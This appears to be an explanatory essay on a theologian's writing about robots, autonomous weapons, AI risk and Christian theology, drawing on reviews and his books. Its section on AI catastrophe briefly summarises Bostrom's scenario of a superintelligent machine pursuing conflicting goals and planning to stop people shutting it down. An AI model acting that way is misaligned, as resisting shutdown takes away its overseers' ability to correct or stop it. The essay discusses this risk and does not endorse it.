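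Reader wanted more philosophy, not just more pages. He agreed that technology raises religious questions, but feared that Smith was treating the whole subject as theological, which he said could look like "biblical imperialism". He thought that discussing presence only in biblical terms put the debate in a "straitjacket". He also doubted that a Christian perspective had anything distinctive to add to current debates about robots.

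That last doubt somewhat weakens the book's central claim, because an atheist could accept everything Smith says about moral injury. Smith's theology matters more in the four tests and in the chapter on ministry, where he writes for people who already accept the Bible's authority and want to know what to do about robots.

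## What does Smith say about weapons, AI catastrophe and the future of theology?

Smith judges most technologies case by case, but he comes close to making an exception for robots that kill. According to Writer of Minds, which gives the fullest account of the war chapter in *Robotic Persons*, Smith argues that such robots would probably lack a soldier's conscience and inhibitions. They would also be bad at judging whom to attack, so they would destroy more indiscriminately. He thinks they would devalue soldiers too, because an army that prefers machines immune to trauma treats human psychology as a defect. In his view, modern armies already dehumanize the enemy and treat their own troops as expendable, and autonomous weapons would make this worse. He also says that more technology in war has historically led to more killing.

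The blogger starts from the same complaint about armies and concludes that fewer people should be in them. The blogger argues that machines destroying other machines would be much better than what happens now, and that a drone is no deadlier to its target than an artillery shell. This seems a good answer to Smith's worry about devaluing soldiers. It works less well for civilians, because the machines would fight just each other only if both sides had them and kept them away from towns. A government that expects to lose no soldiers may also go to war more readily. By the blogger's account, Smith relied on the historical trend instead. That is weaker evidence, because the wars of the 20th century were deadly for many reasons besides technology, including conscription and the size of the armies.

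In a 2009 book, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a robot soldier need only obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. Schieman, in the journal *Existenz*, notes that Arkin cited a US Army mental health survey of soldiers who had served in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

The blogger applies the same standard as Arkin. Smith rejects that standard and objects to the assumption that technology is, or will be, more ethical than people. He writes that the answer to atrocities is to "learn from the ethics of the Lord Jesus Christ". That doesn't help a commander who has to choose next week between sending soldiers and sending machines. But Smith is right not to assume that machines are more ethical, and the blogger shares some of his distrust of the people who develop them.

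Smith also writes that "War is not reducible to mathematical computation". This argument is much stronger against robots that choose human targets than against the Phalanx, a weapon he worked with in the military. The Phalanx mostly shoots at missiles, and predicting where a missile will be is a mathematical computation. Deciding whether a man on a roof is a sniper or a roofer is a different kind of problem, because it depends on what the man intends.

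Kirkus Reviews gives a different impression of the chapter. According to its reviewer, Smith suggests that AI in war might "minimize collateral damage" and bring humanitarian and medical aid to combat zones. Most likely, he sets out the case for war robots before disputing it. The publisher's description of *Robotic Persons* follows that order, beginning with the argument that these robots would eliminate war and then adding that "there is much more to the story". Smith may also welcome robots that carry the wounded while opposing robots that shoot, and the passages the blogger quotes leave little doubt that he opposes the latter.

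### Judging sex but not war

The blogger's sharpest objection comes from comparing the war chapter with the one on sex robots, where Smith treats robots as moral agents that can refuse their owners. The blogger asks why robots that can judge a sexual encounter can't judge a target.

Smith could reasonably answer that it makes sense to trust machines to refuse but not to shoot, because a robot that fires by mistake kills someone, whereas mistakenly refusing sex only disappoints its owner. By the same reasoning, he could accept a weapon that can veto a human order to fire but can't fire on its own.

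But the reason he gives is that war needs a kind of judgment that computation can't supply, and telling whether a sexual encounter is abusive surely needs it too. So the objection succeeds against Smith's reasoning, although his policy may be defensible. If he gave up on robot moral agency in *Robot Theology*, as John Reader's review suggests, he no longer faces the objection, but he would have to defend the sex robot's refusal purely by its effect on the owner.

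### *Violent Tech*

By October 2022, Metacast listed the ethics of war among Smith's research interests, and *Violent Tech* came out in July 2023. The book covers much more than robots. Smith starts with how violence and technology combine, then moves on to "Violent Technology and Texts", where the texts presumably include the Bible. Helen Paynter, who directs a centre for the study of the Bible and violence, wrote one of the book's endorsements.

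The third chapter, "DARPA and Death Machines: A Love Story", is about the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA makes it hard to separate violent technology from peaceful technology, because it also funded the network that became the internet and early work on self-driving cars.

Smith then turns to how video games affect people's view of violence. This extends his worry that people who abuse robots will pick up bad habits. The US Army has also used a video game to attract recruits, releasing the shooting game *America's Army* in 2002.

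The last full chapter is on just war theory, the largely Christian tradition that sets conditions for going to war and for fighting it. Soldiers must not target civilians, for example, or do harm out of proportion to the military gain. Smith's earlier complaint about robots' aim and Arkin's defence of robots both fit the rule on civilians, so the theory can't settle their disagreement without evidence of how the weapons perform.

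Smith titles his conclusion "Guns to Gardens". American churches use this name for events where volunteers cut up unwanted guns and turn the metal into garden tools, inspired by Isaiah's prophecy that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. The title puts household guns alongside military robots, but it doesn't commit Smith to any particular gun law.

The foreword is by Elke Schwarz, a political theorist and critic of military AI. Her *Silicon Valley Goes to War* begins with a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener thought computers and people worked on such different time scales that replacing human decisions in war with computers could end in disaster. In 2021 Smith objected that robots would judge badly. Wiener's point is perhaps stronger, because a person supervising a very fast weapon may have no time to judge at all.

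### Will AI kill everyone?

In 2021 Smith seemed to take AI catastrophe very seriously. He wrote that the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom "ought to alarm evangelicals". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that if a machine became much more intelligent than people, it might pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and they might be unable to stop it. In 2023 Smith told U.S. Catholic that Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were at one extreme, expecting the end of humanity, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was at the other, expecting utopia. Smith didn't see why it had to be either, and said he didn't think technology was "deterministic or fatalistic".

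This is mostly a change of emphasis, though it looks like a reversal. In 2021 Smith used Bostrom mainly to argue that people should plan for AI instead of arguing about when it will arrive. He wanted alarm about AI to get evangelicals talking about robot personhood, which is not the subject of Bostrom's book.

Smith and Bostrom also mean different things by "existential risk". Bostrom means a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. The publisher's description of *Robotic Persons* places the "existential risks" in work, war and sex, so Smith seems to mean threats to human value and dignity. He had not argued that AI would wipe people out, so he had no such argument to withdraw, but he did go from recommending Bostrom to presenting him as an extreme.

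That is a bit unfair to Bostrom, who thinks disaster is avoidable and depends largely on whether people learn to control such a machine before they build it. In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, about how people might live if everything went well. Smith told U.S. Catholic that the outcome depends on whether people ask the right questions, which is fairly close to Bostrom's view.

Smith gave the magazine several reasons to be calmer. He said that films like *The Terminator* have shaped how people imagine AI, and that people have long worked in teams with machines. He also said that new tools, such as the medieval plough, change society slowly, and that fire can cook a meal or burn the house down. These reasons don't address the machine that Bostrom worries about, which could plan to stop people from shutting it down and could leave them far less time to adapt than the centuries over which the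 plough spread.

Smith instead stresses harms that have already happened. Besides lost jobs, he mentioned hiring software that passes over applicants because of their name or sex, and Google searches for Black hair that once returned pornographic images of Black women. He may have been thinking of Safiya Noble's finding about searches for "black girls". He also mentioned a Microsoft chatbot (Tay, in 2016) that made racist remarks and had to be taken offline within hours. Users had deliberately goaded Tay, so the case is evidence about malicious users as much as about bad training data. In his 2023 review of *Person, Thing, Robot*, Smith wrote that nobody needs advanced AI to see the potential for harm, because "simple mathematical models" are enough.

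These are good reasons to address bias, but they don't make a catastrophe any less likely. In her chapter of Gunkel's *Handbook on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Rebecca Johnson describes an "AI-ethics" community concerned with immediate effects on people and an "AI-safety" community more concerned with existential threats. By 2023 Smith clearly had more in common with the AI-ethics community.

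He seems to have kept this view. In an undated interview with theFormed.life, some time after *Violent Tech*, he described general AI as unpredictable, possibly transformative and flawed. He said it might solve some of the bigger problems but "will never be a perfect creation", because there is still sin. This is a reasonable objection to Kurzweil's utopia if you share Smith's theology, but it doesn't make Bostrom's scenario less worrying, because that scenario involves a powerful machine with imperfect goals.

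In his podcast episode on whether AI would kill us all, Sprinkle described Smith as "somewhat hopeful" but realistic about how easily people could abuse AI without careful regulation. That description concerns human misuse more than what AI might do by itself. No statement dated 2024 or later was found in which Smith says how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

### Trusting code as people once trusted God

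Smith's 2024 chapter in Gunkel's handbook is about a less dramatic danger, that people will stop questioning computers' decisions. In the abstract, Smith compares society's "moral blindness" and trust in code to its former trust in divine providence, the belief that God guides events for good even when people can't see how. If a bank's software turns down a loan, the applicant and the clerk may both assume the decision is right, even though neither can see the reason for it. A farmer might once have trusted that a bad harvest was for the best. In both cases, trust can stop people asking whether anyone is to blame.

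Smith writes that belief in God led to many scientific discoveries, but that Christian thinking about technology also contributed to an "over-realized vision" of it. He is probably adapting a term from theology, where an over-realized hope treats what God has promised for the end of time as if it were already here. If so, the mistake is to expect salvation from technology now. He still finds some hope in the debate, because he thinks AI can serve as a mirror that shows people what is wrong with their assumptions about being human.

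The comparison with providence describes how people defer to code better than it explains why they do. People can count how often a navigation app gets them home, and auditors can test a lending program for bias, but nobody can test providence like that. Belief in providence also didn't always make people passive, since Job and many of the Psalms are full of complaints to God. The comparison is slightly awkward for a pastor too, because it could suggest that trusting providence was also a mistake. Smith presumably means that people have moved their trust from God to something that doesn't deserve it, which Christians call idolatry.

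This is a rather abstract case for giving communities of faith a say in AI ethics. Soraj Hongladarom's chapter on Buddhism in the same handbook is a more practical example of what a religion can contribute. According to T.D. Wilson, who reviewed the handbook in 2025 but did not discuss Smith's chapter, Hongladarom judges AI by whether it increases or reduces *dukkha*, or suffering. Smith diagnoses a problem in his abstract but gives no such test there, although he had already proposed four tests in *Robot Theology*.

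Schwarz also contributed to Gunkel's handbook, which is one more reason to think that its "Joshua Smith" is the man whose foreword she wrote.

### *AI for Christian Theology*

Smith mostly used theology to judge technology in his earlier books, but in *AI for Christian Theology* (2026) he uses AI to rethink theology. According to the publisher's description, Smith presents Christianity as a tradition that has always reinvented itself. Its scriptures combine fragments of law, prophecy and poetry, and believers have expressed the faith in new ways in each new setting, of which AI is the latest. He calls this process "remix", and the book's appendix is titled "A Remix Manifesto for AI and the Church".

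Smith takes the main Christian doctrines in turn, starting with Genesis and reaching the last judgment in the seventh of ten chapters. Two chapter titles, "The Flesh Shall Stream" and "The Flesh Made Code", play on the Gospel of John, in which the Word becomes flesh. He is evidently still interested in how much a body matters, which he discussed earlier in *Robotic Persons* and *Robot Theology*. The last two chapters are on "resistance". He can hardly mean that Christians should avoid technology, because in 2023 he criticised those who do for "digital monasticism". None of the chapter titles mentions law, rights or personhood.

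No independent review has turned up since the e-book of Smith's new work came out on 29 May 2026. The publisher's page carries endorsements from Gunkel, from Eve Poole, who wrote *Robot Souls*, and from Kate Ott, a Christian ethicist who had also endorsed *Violent Tech*. Ott compares the chapters to letters and says they take readers beyond "doomsayers and ideologues", which fits what Smith said about Bostrom and Kurzweil. Publishers print only favourable comments, so these are better evidence of what the book is like than of whether its arguments are sound.

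The idea of remix may come partly from Gunkel, who published *Of Remixology* in 2016. The publisher also describes Smith's book as "resisting binaries", and in his 2023 review Smith had agreed with Gunkel that binary thinking creates artificial divisions. The tone differs greatly from that of *Robotic Persons*, which draws a firm line between humans and robots. Smith may still hold to that distinction. Poole writes of the "relational vocation of imago dei", and a vocation that God gave to humans would fit Smith's 2021 view that the image lies in what God intends for them.

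The publisher's phrase "resisting binaries" doesn't show that Smith has changed his mind about sex either. Writers on gender often use such language, but the publisher doesn't apply it to gender or sexuality. As far as is known, Smith has not withdrawn the remarks about queer people that Kirkus Reviews criticised.

Evangelical readers will probably want to know what a remix is allowed to change. Biblical writers reworked older texts. Chronicles retells much of Samuel and Kings, and most scholars think Matthew and Luke used Mark. But evangelicals believe that God inspired those writers and that the Bible is now complete, so they can accept this and still deny that anyone today may do the same. The publisher says the book celebrates both "fidelity and transformation", which leaves the limit unclear. Preachers regularly use current examples to explain doctrine, and a pastor who uses algorithms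 to explain the Fall is doing the same. But most Southern Baptist congregations would want to replace a pastor who concluded from algorithms that the Fall never happened.
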